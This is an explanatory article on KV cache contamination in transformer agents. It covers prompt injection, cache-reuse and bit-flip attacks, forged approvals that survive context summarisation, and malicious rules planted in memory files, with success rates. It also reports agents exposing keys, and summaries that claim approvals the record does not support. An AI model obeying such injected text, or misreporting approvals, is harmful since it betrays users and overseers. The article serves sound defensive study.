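# Key-value cache contamination as a source of persistent influence in transformer-based agents

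## What is a KV cache, and what would it mean to contaminate one?

A key-value (KV) cache stores the intermediate results that a transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models, computes as it processes text. For each piece of text, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and uses them each time it produces the next piece. This avoids a great deal of repeated computation. It also makes the model's next output depend on stored numbers, which in some systems remain after the text they came from is gone.

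Suppose an AI agent reads a web page that contains hostile instructions. The operator notices and deletes the page from the conversation, but the software keeps using the existing cache, parts of which were computed while the page was still there. Researchers who study KV cache contamination test whether those parts can continue to influence the agent, and how strongly. Most of their experiments date from 2026.

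### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step followed by a small network (the MLP) that works on each position separately. *TokenGate* (2026), a paper on faster input processing, describes both in the standard notation. Each part adds its output to a running vector for each position, here called the token's state.

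*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) points out that attention is the only operation that lets one token affect another. A web page can therefore influence a later token only through attention at some layer.

Within a layer, three learned linear maps turn each token's state into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the token at position $t$, attention then computes

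$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t} a_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad a_{ti}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp\!\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The dot product of the token's query with the key at position $i$ gives a score. The exponential and the division (together, the softmax) turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights, and after one more linear map the model adds it to the token's state. A layer runs several such computations side by side, called heads.

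Both sums stop at $t$ because attention is causal, meaning that a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. Later tokens therefore can't change a token's keys and values once the model has computed them, so it makes sense to store them. But above the first layer, keys and values also depend on all earlier tokens, so the same sentence gets different keys and values after a different opening paragraph.

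### Prefill, decoding and the size of the store

A model handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel and stores the keys and values of every token at every layer. In decoding, it produces output one token at a time. For each new token, it computes one query, key and value per head, appends the key and value to the cache, and attends over the whole cache. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the cache as "write-once per token and read-forever". One cache entry consists of the keys and values stored for a single token position across all layers.

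Entries are large. Each one takes

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, is old by now, but several of the contamination experiments use it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8B model 32 layers, a model dimension of 4,096 and 32 attention heads, hence a head dimension of 128. The 32 query heads share only 8 key-value heads, a design that keeps the cache small. At 2 bytes per number, an entry takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. Singh arrives at the same figure, 0.13 MB. To name the token itself, one out of a vocabulary of 128,000, takes 17 bits. A conversation of 128,000 tokens fills about 16.8 GB, slightly more than the model's own weights at the same precision.

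Newer designs shrink the cache. Qwen3.6-27B has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model but stores half as much per token, 65,536 bytes, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. The other 48 keep a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each token. This state has no separate slot for each token, so an application cannot remove one passage from it the way it can drop entries from a cache. Experiments on contamination mostly concern cache entries, and their results do not carry over to hybrid models like this one without further work.

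### How outside text enters an agent's context

A chatbot's context contains mainly what the user and the model have written, but an agent's fills up with other material. In the usual agent loop, which OpenAI describes in a post on its coding agent Codex, the model receives a prompt and issues a tool call, the software runs the tool, and the process repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead. After every step, Codex appends the tool calls and the model's reasoning to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again (InfoQ, 2026).

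Because the agent resends its whole context at each step, the total amount of text sent grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps ends with a context of 50,000 tokens but has submitted 1,275,000 in total. Exact prefix caching avoids most of the repeated computation. When a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored entries for those tokens and runs prefill only on the rest. With Llama-3.1-8B, this agent's cache would grow to 6.6 GB over the session.

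Some of the material an agent reads comes from strangers, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or a tool result, to change what it does. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it similarly and adds that the most effective real cases increasingly resemble social engineering.

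The unwanted text also doesn't have to be hostile. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing passages from a cache, lists three cases: a retrieved passage with an outdated fact, a wrong result from a stale tool call, and an imported skill file (a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job) containing adversarial instructions. In each case, the problem becomes apparent only after prefill, when the passage is already in the cache and thousands of tokens follow it.

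### Prefix, source span, suffix

Li and colleagues split such a context into three consecutive parts,

$$x = p \oplus e \oplus s,$$

where $\oplus$ means "followed by". The prefix $p$ is everything before the unwanted passage. The source span $e$ is the passage itself, and the suffix $s$ is everything after it. Striking the passage leaves the edited text $\tilde{x} = p \oplus s$. Write $KV(x)$ for the cache that prefill produces from $x$.

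Before the edit, the system holds $KV(x)$. After the edit, it should hold $KV(\tilde{x})$, which is what the model would have computed had the passage never arrived. The two caches agree on the prefix, because causal attention prevents the source span from affecting earlier positions. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, checked this by changing one field in a prompt, and the entries before the field deviated by exactly 0.0. The caches differ on the suffix.

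A KV cache is contaminated when content outside the currently authorised text has made it differ from the cache that text alone would produce. The authorised text is what the application now intends the model to work from. Recomputation, which means running prefill again on the authorised text, removes the difference by construction. However, it takes a lot of compute, because the work depends on the length of the text that follows the removed passage. To remove a 100-token passage followed by 30,000 tokens, the system has to process all 30,000 again.

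The definition deliberately excludes the effects of storing keys and values at reduced precision, which many systems do to save memory. This makes the cache differ from an exact one, but no outside content is responsible. The definition also excludes influence carried by the remaining text, which is a more important exclusion. Suppose the agent read the hostile page and then wrote a plan that follows its instructions. If the operator deletes the page but leaves the plan, a fresh prefill on the remaining text will still process the plan, so the page has a lasting effect even though the cache is clean. Finding that a passage's effect persists after its removal is therefore not enough to show contamination. The experiment also needs a run with a cache recomputed from the same remaining text.

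Contamination is not always harmful. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the example of a record that reads "Duration = 12 hours", followed by an update to 18 with an instruction to use the earlier unit. The old number is out of date, but the word "hours" is still needed. If an application removes the whole record, whatever later cache entries retain of it includes both the unit and the outdated number. Whether removing that residue would help depends on the next question.

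### Two routes

Li and colleagues explain why deletion is hard by distinguishing two routes through which the source span can influence a later token. The token can attend directly to the span's own entries, or it can be influenced indirectly by attending to suffix entries that the model computed while the span was still visible. Deleting the span's entries from the cache, or masking them so that they receive zero attention weight, closes the direct route but leaves the suffix entries unchanged.

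For example, suppose a model has two layers and every state is a single number. In the first layer, the source token has a value of 4 and all other tokens have a value of 0. A suffix token gives the source a weight of 0.25, so its attention output is 0.25 × 4 = 1.0. Without the source, the output would have been 0, so the suffix token's state has shifted by 1.0. If the second layer uses the state as its value, the suffix token's second-layer value is also 1.0 higher than in a clean cache.

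If we now delete the source's entries in both layers, the suffix token's second-layer entry still carries the source's influence. A new token that gives the suffix token a weight of 0.5 in that layer receives 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 that the edited text alone would not have supplied.

Deletion can strengthen the indirect route. Attention weights must sum to one, so when an entry is removed, the weights on the remaining entries increase proportionally. Suppose the new token's second-layer attention weights would be 0.2 on the source and 0.4 on the suffix token without the deletion. If the source is deleted and the query stays the same, the direct contribution falls to zero and the indirect contribution, through the suffix token, rises from 0.4 to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

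Only deletion experiments can show how strong this route is in practice. If the suffix token in the example had given the source a weight of 0.01, the new token would have received 0.02. In a real model, the states have thousands of dimensions, and later layers may amplify a shift, cancel it, or leave it with no effect on the output.

The example needs two layers because first-layer keys and values come straight from a token's embedding and its position, before any attention has taken place, so they contain nothing from neighbouring tokens. Graef (2024) uses this property in *Transformer tricks* for models with rotary position encoding, which marks position by rotating queries and keys. These models can compute the first layer's queries, keys and values for the entire vocabulary in advance and look them up at run time, which would be impossible if they depended on context. The indirect route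 therefore begins at the second layer and is available in 31 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B.

From the second layer on, the unwanted passage can also influence tokens indirectly. A suffix token that gives the passage no attention weight may attend to another suffix token that did attend to it, which changes the first token's third-layer entry. Recomputing only the tokens that attended to the passage is therefore not enough.

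Position slightly complicates the comparison of the two caches. Removing a passage moves every suffix token to an earlier position, and under rotary encoding this shift alone changes the token's key. The change depends only on the passage's length. To isolate the effect of the content, researchers either keep the old positions or rotate the stored keys to the new ones, as Li and colleagues do in one of their baselines.

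### Three situations under one name

Security writers use "contamination", "poisoning" and "hijacking" of a cache for situations that differ in where the unwanted text is when the model acts.

In ordinary prompt injection, the hostile page is still in the context and has its entries in the cache, so both routes are open and the agent may well obey it. But the cache is exactly the one that the current text produces, and an exact cache only avoids recomputing the same numbers. By the definition above, there is no gap between the cache and the text, and so no contamination, however bad the outcome. The remedy is to find the page and remove it from the context.

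Contamination in the strict sense begins when text is removed but state computed from it remains. This can happen when an application deletes or masks a passage but keeps the cache entries for the tokens after it, or when it replaces a long history with a summary but keeps the entries the model computed while writing that summary. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) covers both cases with an image as the source. In the summary case, later tokens attend only to the system prompt and the summary, not to the image or the earlier turns. A person who checks the remaining text would see no image, but the summary's entries may have been computed while the model could still attend to it.

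The state may also come from another request. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that exact prefix caching does not cause contamination between requests, because it reuses entries only when all preceding tokens are the same, and identical tokens give identical entries. To reuse more entries, some systems use position-independent reuse, which matches a chunk of text wherever it appears, regardless of what came before it. But the stored entries also reflect the text that preceded the chunk when the model first processed it. An attacker can submit a common document with a crafted passage in front. A later user whose request includes that document may then receive entries computed after the attacker's passage, even though the request contains no hostile text. *HIJACKKV* reports that putting different prefixes in front of the same text typically changed its keys by about 50%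 and its values by about 25%, compared with a version with no prefix.

Not all of the damage from such reuse is contamination. Li and colleagues distinguish over-conditioned entries, which retain a passage they should not, from under-conditioned entries, which lack context they should have. A chunk taken from another request can be both. When Zhang and colleagues reused chunks without recomputation and without any attack, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, fell from 73% to 58%. Missing context alone can cause a drop like that, so worse answers after reuse are weak evidence of contamination.

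Output containing a specific detail that appeared only in the earlier request is better evidence of contamination. *KV-Repurpose* (2026), a testbed for this kind of reuse, reports a simple case. The model processed a prompt in which a family name came before a passage of text. Only the passage's entries were saved and reused in a new prompt that asked for the name. The model could still occasionally reproduce the name, although it was in neither the saved passage nor the new prompt. The paper reports this as an observation made during development and gives no success rate. To prevent such leakage, the testbed builds every reusable cache from the document alone.

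Removal and reuse can also occur together. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning*, Zhu, Jung and Szyller (2026) study a system that discards a model's reasoning but saves the cache of the response that followed it, for use in other users' queries. They compare the response's "conditioned" cache, computed with the reasoning in context, to its "plain" cache, computed from the response alone, and call the difference the residual. If the system is meant to keep only the response, that residual is contamination in the sense defined here.

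## Does the cache carry anything that the text does not?

In ordinary use, the cache carries nothing that the text does not. A model with fixed weights computes its cache from the tokens alone, so anyone who has the text and the weights can rebuild it. This is a strong argument for scepticism about cache contamination, and anyone who claims that contamination occurs has to show where the argument fails.

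### The sceptic's case

Because attention is causal, each cache entry depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. If two texts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, their first 5,000 entries match at every layer, regardless of who sent the texts or what comes after those tokens.

Let $x$ be the current text and $C$ the cache in memory. The probabilities of the next token depend on $C$, and normally

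$$C = KV(x),$$

so they depend on $x$ alone.

The cache holds no information beyond what is in the text, even though each entry takes up far more memory than its token. The model calculates the cache from the text, and a calculation can't add information to its input. A given text therefore has exactly one possible cache. This is true even when the model samples tokens at random, because the software appends each sampled token to the text and the model computes the next entry from it. A transcript that includes the sampled tokens determines the cache just as a prompt does.

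Suppose an agent reads a hostile page and starts to misbehave. While the page is in the context, attributing the misbehaviour to the cache or to the text describes the same causal chain, in which the page affects the cache entries and the entries affect the output. The model can be said to be in a compromised state stored in the cache, but the sceptic replies that a second copy of the model on another machine will reach the same state from the transcript alone.

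Experiments support the premise that recomputation gives the same result each time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports on 80 multi-turn tool-use episodes run on two serving engines, one request at a time, with a model that always picks the most likely token. When the engines did not reuse stored entries between requests, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability in all ten configurations.

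If the sceptic is right, developers can find out why an agent misbehaves by reading its context, and can correct the misbehaviour by editing that context and running prefill again. Studying cache entries might explain how an injection takes effect, but it would not uncover a separate danger.

### Where the argument stops

All of this rests on $C = KV(x)$, and software can break that equation.

The easiest way to make the cache carry something that the text does not is to delete a passage from the text but keep the cache entries for the tokens after it. Two agents can then have identical transcripts and different caches, because only one of them processed the deleted passage.

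The equation still holds under exact prefix caching, but it also fails under position-independent reuse, because the cache then depends on someone else's text as well as on $x$.

Finally, an attacker can change the entries directly. Zhang and colleagues list several such attacks. CacheTrap flips bits in stored value vectors, HistorySwap overwrites part of a running cache with entries computed from another topic, and a third method adds noise to the keys, zeroes them or rotates them. These attacks need access to the serving system, which the author of a web page does not have. Still, CacheTrap produced targeted misclassifications without changing the input or the weights, so the model evidently follows its cache entries when they don't match the text.

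In a system where none of this happens, the sceptic is right apart from rounding.

### Rounding errors

The same text can produce slightly different cache entries in prefill and decoding, because rounding can make a floating-point sum depend on the order of addition. In 16-bit floating point (FP16), 2048 + 1 gives 2048, because the format cannot represent 2049. Adding 1 to 2048 twice therefore gives 2048, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 2048 gives 2050. A GPU sums thousands of products for each cache entry, and the order can depend on how many tokens it processes at once, which differs between prefill and decoding.

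Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared generation with the cache to generation that recomputed everything at each step, using three older open-weight models on school mathematics problems. In 16-bit arithmetic (FP16), every pair of outputs diverged within 128 tokens, even when the model always took the most likely token. In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), the two methods produced identical tokens.

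In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5 write three attempts at each of 200 science questions and then merge them into one answer. At the start of the merge, Lorup compared continuing from the live cache with continuing from a cache rebuilt by prefill from exactly the same tokens. In BF16, a 16-bit format, the continuations differed on 166 questions and the final answers on 49. The number of correct answers was nearly the same, at 93 with the live cache and 95 with the rebuilt one. A follow-up repeated the comparison in FP32 on the same 200 token sequences and found no differences between the continuations.

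In agents, a changed token may alter a tool call and therefore the rest of the episode. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that reusing a prefix instead of recomputing it changed 37.4% of episodes for Qwen2.5-7B with 16-bit weights, and 82.5% with weights compressed to 4 bits. The outcome also depended on the server's history. The llama.cpp engine keeps a second store of whole conversations by default, and with that store active, 20.0% to 28.7% of episodes changed between runs of the same workload.

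That last result complicates the sceptic's position, because earlier requests can affect a later answer even under exact prefix caching. None of these experiments included an attacker, but they give good reasons to doubt that one could use this effect to plant content.

- The two caches in each comparison come from the same tokens. Their difference reflects the order of the sums, and no outside passage went into it.
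- The differences are small. Lorup measured a relative difference of about 1.2% in BF16, far below the shifts that a different prefix caused in the *HIJACKKV* experiments, though the models and the measures differ.
- Rounding changes the output mainly where two tokens are almost equally likely. Chodavarapu and Xu link early changes to the model's own uncertainty. In Lorup's data the first token after the boundary never changed, and the first difference came a median of 88 tokens later.
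- The changes showed little direction in Lorup's data, where nine questions came out right only with the live cache and eleven only with the rebuilt one. Chodavarapu and Xu do report higher accuracy with the cache in 8 of 9 conditions, which they read as a systematic bias. A bias in arithmetic accuracy is still a long way from an attacker's account number.

Rounding may change whether an agent obeys an injection when the decision is already close, but it could not plausibly supply the injection itself. Software faults may have larger effects. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a user's report that accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% when prefix caching interacted badly with recomputation in the vLLM engine.

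A difference between a cached run and a recomputed run is weak evidence of contamination by itself, because many clean runs differ too. The useful measure is how often a specific outcome chosen by the attacker occurs over many trials.

### The agent's own replies

An injected passage can still affect an agent after being removed, through text the agent wrote because of it, like the leftover plan described earlier. Recomputing the cache does not remove that text.

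The model's own replies are the most immediate carrier of influence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) edited chat histories so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, although nobody had attacked the models. Large models showed the effect too, but Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

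*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes the same problem in tasks that a user explains over several messages. The model guesses early on what the user wants, and the guess stays in the context after the user corrects it. On average, this makes a correct answer less likely than if the context held only the user's messages. Leaving out the model's earlier replies recovers much of the lost accuracy. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) altered past replies in recorded conversations and found that later outcomes changed, even after controlling for the length of the history.

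The agent's actions may also leave traces outside the context, in files or databases. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varied the agent's record and the state of the world separately, and reported that correcting only the record can make matters worse.

### Text summaries

Long-running agents eventually fill their context. Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and similar tools then mostly ask a model to summarise the work so far, discard the old context and continue from the summary, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). When the agent continues from the text alone, its new cache is computed from the summary, so anything harmful in the summary still reaches the agent.

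*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested whether a forged approval in a document could survive summarisation, using the summarising components of nine coding-agent harnesses (the software that runs a model's tools and manages its context). Five of the harnesses flatten the conversation into one string before summarising it, with only text labels to mark who said what. In those five, the summary presented the forged approval as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of trials. This never happened in the four harnesses that keep each message's role in a separate field.

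Dabirsiaghi also ran one product, pi, from start to finish. The agent carried out the attacker's command in about half of the sessions with the forged line and in none of the paired sessions, which were identical except that they lacked the line. This is good evidence that the forged line was responsible.

The summary's place in the new context may give it extra weight. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,108 recorded automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the harness inserted the model-written summary as a user message.

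Summaries can mislead an agent without any attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied summaries that small open-weight models wrote for their own later use. On new instances of held-out tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of another's claimed an approval that the record did not support. Chu tested whether such claims affected the agent's actions by restoring the environment to the moment of compaction and rerunning the agent with the claim replaced by neutral filler. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 of 120 runs.

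That figure comes from runs pooled after the fact, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. For invented restrictions, such as a claim that publishing needs approval, the planned test found no significant effect. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) offers compatible but less controlled evidence. It analysed a widely used summarising method and traced 29 of 35 failed runs to an action that carried out a specific entry in the summary.

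### Memory files and later sessions

Memory files carry text from one session to the next. Many agents load notes about the user or the project at the start of each session. If an injected instruction gets into those notes, the agent reads it as new input each time.

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted one malicious rule in a memory file in a fictional software engineer's workspace, then gave the agent an ordinary task. The rule was designed to make the agent do one of three things: write code that exposes a private key, install a package version with known vulnerabilities, or recommend a particular credit card. Each cell below gives the attack success rate over ten trials. The first two models ran in Claude Code and the other two in Codex.

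| Model | Expose key | Install vulnerable package | Recommend card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Newer models have since replaced all four. The columns are not comparable because each rule was in a different file. The results are also noisy with ten trials. Haiku exposed the key in 80% of these sessions, but in only 60% of the first sessions of a second experiment with the same rule.

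That second experiment ran three sessions in a row, with an unrelated task in the middle. Haiku's rate for the exposed key rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the last. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code file from the first session, which already contained the malicious snippet and made it look normal. Opus refused every time, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten sequences, so a weaker model could have obeyed it in a later session.

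*Bad Memory* assumes that the attacker's text is already in the memory file. In early attempts, the team found it hard to get the agents to overwrite their own memory files with instructions from untrusted content. Two other studies include this step and report high success rates, but their set-ups make it easier.

In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the whole process cross-session stored prompt injection. Their benchmark has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance. An agent first receives an adversarial request and may save something from it. The researchers then discard the conversation, keep only the saved state, and start a new session with a harmless request. Averaged over five models, the agent saved the content in 77.4% of attempts. The later session loaded it in 86.3% of those cases, and it then changed the agent's behaviour as intended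 in 64.6%. The full attack succeeded 41.9% of the time.

The averages combine very different results. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 saved 37.0% of the injections and acted on every one that it later loaded, while Llama-3.1-8B saved 96.3% and acted on 39.6% of those it loaded. False facts succeeded end to end 73.6% of the time, compared with 6.8% for attempts to change the agent's preferences. Saved content was loaded every time if it was in files that the agent always loads, and about half the time if the agent had to search for it.

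In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) placed an instruction in a document or message, removed it and opened a new session with the agent's memory intact. They tested OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash. When the agent had retained a rule from external content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the combination. Across all 576 exposures per combination, the share was 49.5% to 62.5%. However, the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent was prompted again if it had not saved the rule. The rates therefore apply to agents whose users ask them to adopt outside conventions, and probably overstate the risk of merely reading a page.

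In a smaller test in *MemHarmBench*, Claude Code viewed a web page with an instruction hidden in an image, then followed that instruction in a new session in 40.0% of cases. With a clean image as a control, it made the same choice in 2.5% of cases. Such influence can also last through unrelated work. With GPT-5, the success rate among retained rules fell from 70% immediately afterwards to 60% after four ordinary sessions. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) likewise found high success rates in several settings after five harmless interactions.

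All these studies discard the earlier conversation and start the later session from text. Their attacks would work even on a server that stores no KV cache entries between requests. The studies are strong evidence that injections persist in agents, but not that the KV cache is contaminated.

The difference between a contaminated cache and contaminated text is easy to miss because "contamination" can refer to either. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses "memory contamination" for false facts that a model writes into its notes by mistake and later retrieves as premises. Its remedy is to check each fact against its source before saving it, which would not help with a stale cache.

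### A test that separates the explanations

To find out whether the cache contributes anything, an experiment has to hold the tokens fixed and vary only the cache.

Let $x'$ be the text that remains after an application has removed the passage, including everything the agent wrote in the meantime. Let $C_{\text{kept}}$ be the cache that the system kept, and let $x_0$ be the text of a comparable run in which the passage never appeared. If $A$ is the attacker's chosen outcome, the total lasting effect of the passage splits into two parts:

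$$\begin{aligned}P(A\mid C_{\text{kept}})-P(A\mid KV(x_0)) ={}& \big[P(A\mid C_{\text{kept}})-P(A\mid KV(x'))\big]\\ &+\big[P(A\mid KV(x'))-P(A\mid KV(x_0))\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket compares two caches for the same text, so it measures contamination. The second compares clean caches for two different texts, so it measures what replies, summaries and memory files carry.

Suppose the attacker's outcome occurs in 40% of runs with the kept cache, in 34% of runs after the cache is recomputed, and in 4% of runs that never contained the passage. The lasting effect is 36 percentage points, of which the cache accounts for 6 and the remaining text for 30. A study without the recomputed condition could measure the 36 points but not divide them between the cache and the text. The memory-file studies measure only the effect of the remaining text, since a new session has no kept cache.

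Lorup's experiments show that such a comparison is technically possible. One set used 24 cases in which the live-style and rebuilt caches were known to lead to different continuations. Lorup swapped the keys and values of all 48 layers between the two caches and kept the tokens the same. In all 24 cases, and in both directions, the model produced the continuation that belonged to the cache it had received. A second set, chosen without looking at the outcomes and run on a later version of the model, gave the same result in all 43 cases that diverged. The caches differed only through rounding, not tampering, but the results establish that the cache can determine what a model writes while the text stays constant.

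An experiment on contamination must also give both runs the same recorded agent replies, because an agent that writes new ones after recomputation changes the text along with the cache. Files and databases should start from the same snapshot, as in Chu's study. Because of rounding, the experiment should include many trials and, ideally, use two caches built in the same way. Lorup found that feeding in the tokens one at a time reproduced the live cache bit for bit in all 12 cases tested, while a single prefill did not.

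It also helps to include a run in which the application removes a harmless passage of the same length and keeps the cache. Removing any passage leaves the later entries slightly inconsistent with the text, which alone might make an agent less reliable. If the attacker's outcome is more frequent after removing the hostile passage than after removing the harmless one, and the remaining tokens are identical, the later entries must retain information about the hostile passage's content. At least one audit has applied the fixed-token comparison to agents, but its results are hard to interpret without knowing how a passage affects the entries that follow it.

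## How does an earlier passage shape the cached entries of later tokens?

Li's *Models Take Notes at Prefill* gives the most detailed answer. On this account, a transformer combines facts in its prompt during prefill, before it has to answer. Attention writes many of the resulting conclusions into the cached entries of later tokens, especially punctuation marks and other delimiters. The model's eventual decision draws far more on these entries, which Li calls notes, than on the original text. If the account is right, an application that edits the original text leaves the conclusion in the later entries.

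### The order-status example

In Li's example, a customer-service agent may cancel an order only if its status is pending. The context first gives the status as pending, so the agent should cancel. Then the order ships, and the application changes the word to "shipped" and recomputes the cache entries for that word alone. The agent should now refuse, but according to Li, it will still cancel the order.

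1. During the original prefill, a token that comes after both the status and the rule, such as a full stop, attends to both in the middle layers. Its state shifts towards "cancel".
2. In the layers above, the model computes the full stop's keys and values from the shifted state, so the conclusion enters the cache.
3. The application replaces the entries for the status word but keeps those for the full stop.
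4. At the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its action, a few attention heads in late layers attend to the full stop and similar tokens. They carry "cancel" into the output.

The text now contains "shipped", but the model computed the full stop's cached entries from a text that contained "pending", so the cache is contaminated in the strict sense.

Li tested this with four versions of the cache. The stale version keeps the old status and everything computed after it. The field-only version has fresh entries for the status alone, and the full-downstream version has fresh entries for the status and all later tokens. The fourth comes from a clean prefill of the new text. Li scores each version by its recovery, the share of the clean cache's effect on the decision that it reproduces. In symbols,

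$$R=\frac{m-m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{clean}}-m_{\text{stale}}},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the new action over the old one. If the preference is −4 with the stale cache, 6 with the clean cache and 3.5 with a partly repaired one, the repair has a recovery of 7.5 / 10 = 0.75. Recovery can fall slightly below 0 or rise above 1.

### Four probes

Refreshing the field alone gave a recovery of −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B and near zero on the other models in the main experiments. Recomputing everything after the field as well raised recovery to 1.0. This is the central result for contamination, because the visible text is correct in both cases and only the later cached entries differ.

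The other three tests were meant to locate the influence. Li replaced later entries with clean ones, starting with those that had the largest effect, and recovery rose slowly as more were replaced. Most of the effect came from middle and late layers. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states, could read the correct action from the later tokens during prefill. When Li knocked out the later tokens with the largest effect, the decision reverted to the old action.

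The linear probe is the weakest evidence of the four. A classifier can find information in a state even if the model never uses that information, and Li's probes could read the field's value from the same tokens. So the probe alone can't show that the decision depends on a stored conclusion.

### Four controls

In Li's first control, a rule names one account role that triggers escalation to a human. To separate the conclusion from the field, Li changed the role named in the rule but kept the role in the context the same, which reversed the correct action. Copying the later entries from one version of the prompt into the other carried over the whole reversal, with recoveries of 0.998 to 1.009 on three models. Copying only the entries for the changed word in the rule had no effect (−0.007 to 0.007).

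The later entries therefore contain more than a copy of the field. They might still contain a copy of the changed word in the rule, which the model could compare with the field only when it makes the decision. Another experiment by Li makes this less likely. Li estimated a single direction, balanced across field values, that separates the two conclusions in the model's internal states. Adding the component along that direction at one delimiter in Llama-3.1-8B recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision, compared with 0.01 for a random direction.

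The second control concerns timing. In Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could decode the conclusion from a later delimiter 31% to 39% of the way through the layers, while the answer at the last token was not settled until 73% to 77%. The account predicts this order, although the first range again depends on a probe.

For the third control, Li copied clean entries into the eight later positions with the largest effect, then did the same with eight random later positions. The table also includes a later test on two more model families.

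| Model | Eight strongest positions | Eight random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.53 |

In the first three models, a few particular tokens matter and the rest hardly do. In Gemma and Mistral, any eight later tokens recover about half of the decision, so the influence must be much more spread out. Those two models worked on a different task, a choice between two words, which may explain the difference.

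In the last control, Li inserted a false conclusion by replacing the entries after the field with entries from a prompt that had the opposite conclusion. The field and everything before it stayed intact and still implied the original answer. The decision followed the inserted entries, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02. This test closely resembles the field-only test, because in both the field and the later entries imply opposite answers, so the high recoveries add less independent support than they appear to. The test also showed that the eight strongest positions were enough to reverse the decision in most cases.

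### Which parts of the model do this?

Li also traced the effect to individual components, using 12 test cases per model. Attention accounted for about 60% of the difference at the delimiter in Llama-3.1-8B and 82% to 92% in Gemma-2-9B. In Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B it accounted for roughly half, and the MLPs accounted for the rest. Describing attention as the source of the effect is therefore more accurate for some models than for others.

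Reading the earlier passage's influence from the cache is concentrated in a few heads, although writing it is spread over many tokens and heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the output of 12 of the 1,024 attention heads at the last token recovered 0.78 of the decision, while changing 12 random heads recovered almost none of it. In the other three model families, the recovered share was 0.72 to 0.82.

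Li replaced different parts of the cache with entries from other prompts. Replacing all the later entries with those from a different prompt with the same conclusion barely moved the decision. Replacing only the delimiter entries that hold the conclusion with ones from an opposite case moved it by 0.68 to 0.82, and replacing all the other later entries moved it by 0.18 to 0.32. Li writes that everything apart from these notes is interchangeable, but this overstates the result, since up to a third of the effect came from the other entries.

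### What changes when the model reasons first?

All the results so far come from models that answer immediately. When Li let Qwen3-8B reason before acting, refreshing the field alone was enough, and the rate of correct actions went from 0.00 to 1.00.

The reasoning tokens come after the edit, so the model computes new queries, keys and values for them. One of those tokens can attend directly to the corrected field, and the model can then write out the new value and apply the rule again. This adds a second, correct conclusion to the cache near the end of the context, where the final decision can draw on it, although the old conclusion also remains in the cache.

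In one recorded case, a user's account role changed from verified administrator to suspended, so the agent had to escalate the user's refund request. With a clean cache, it did so after 249 tokens of reasoning. With the stale cache, it reasoned for 269 tokens and then looked up the order as if the user were still verified. With only the role field refreshed in the cache, it escalated the request but needed 926 tokens of reasoning, which offset some of the computation saved in prefill.

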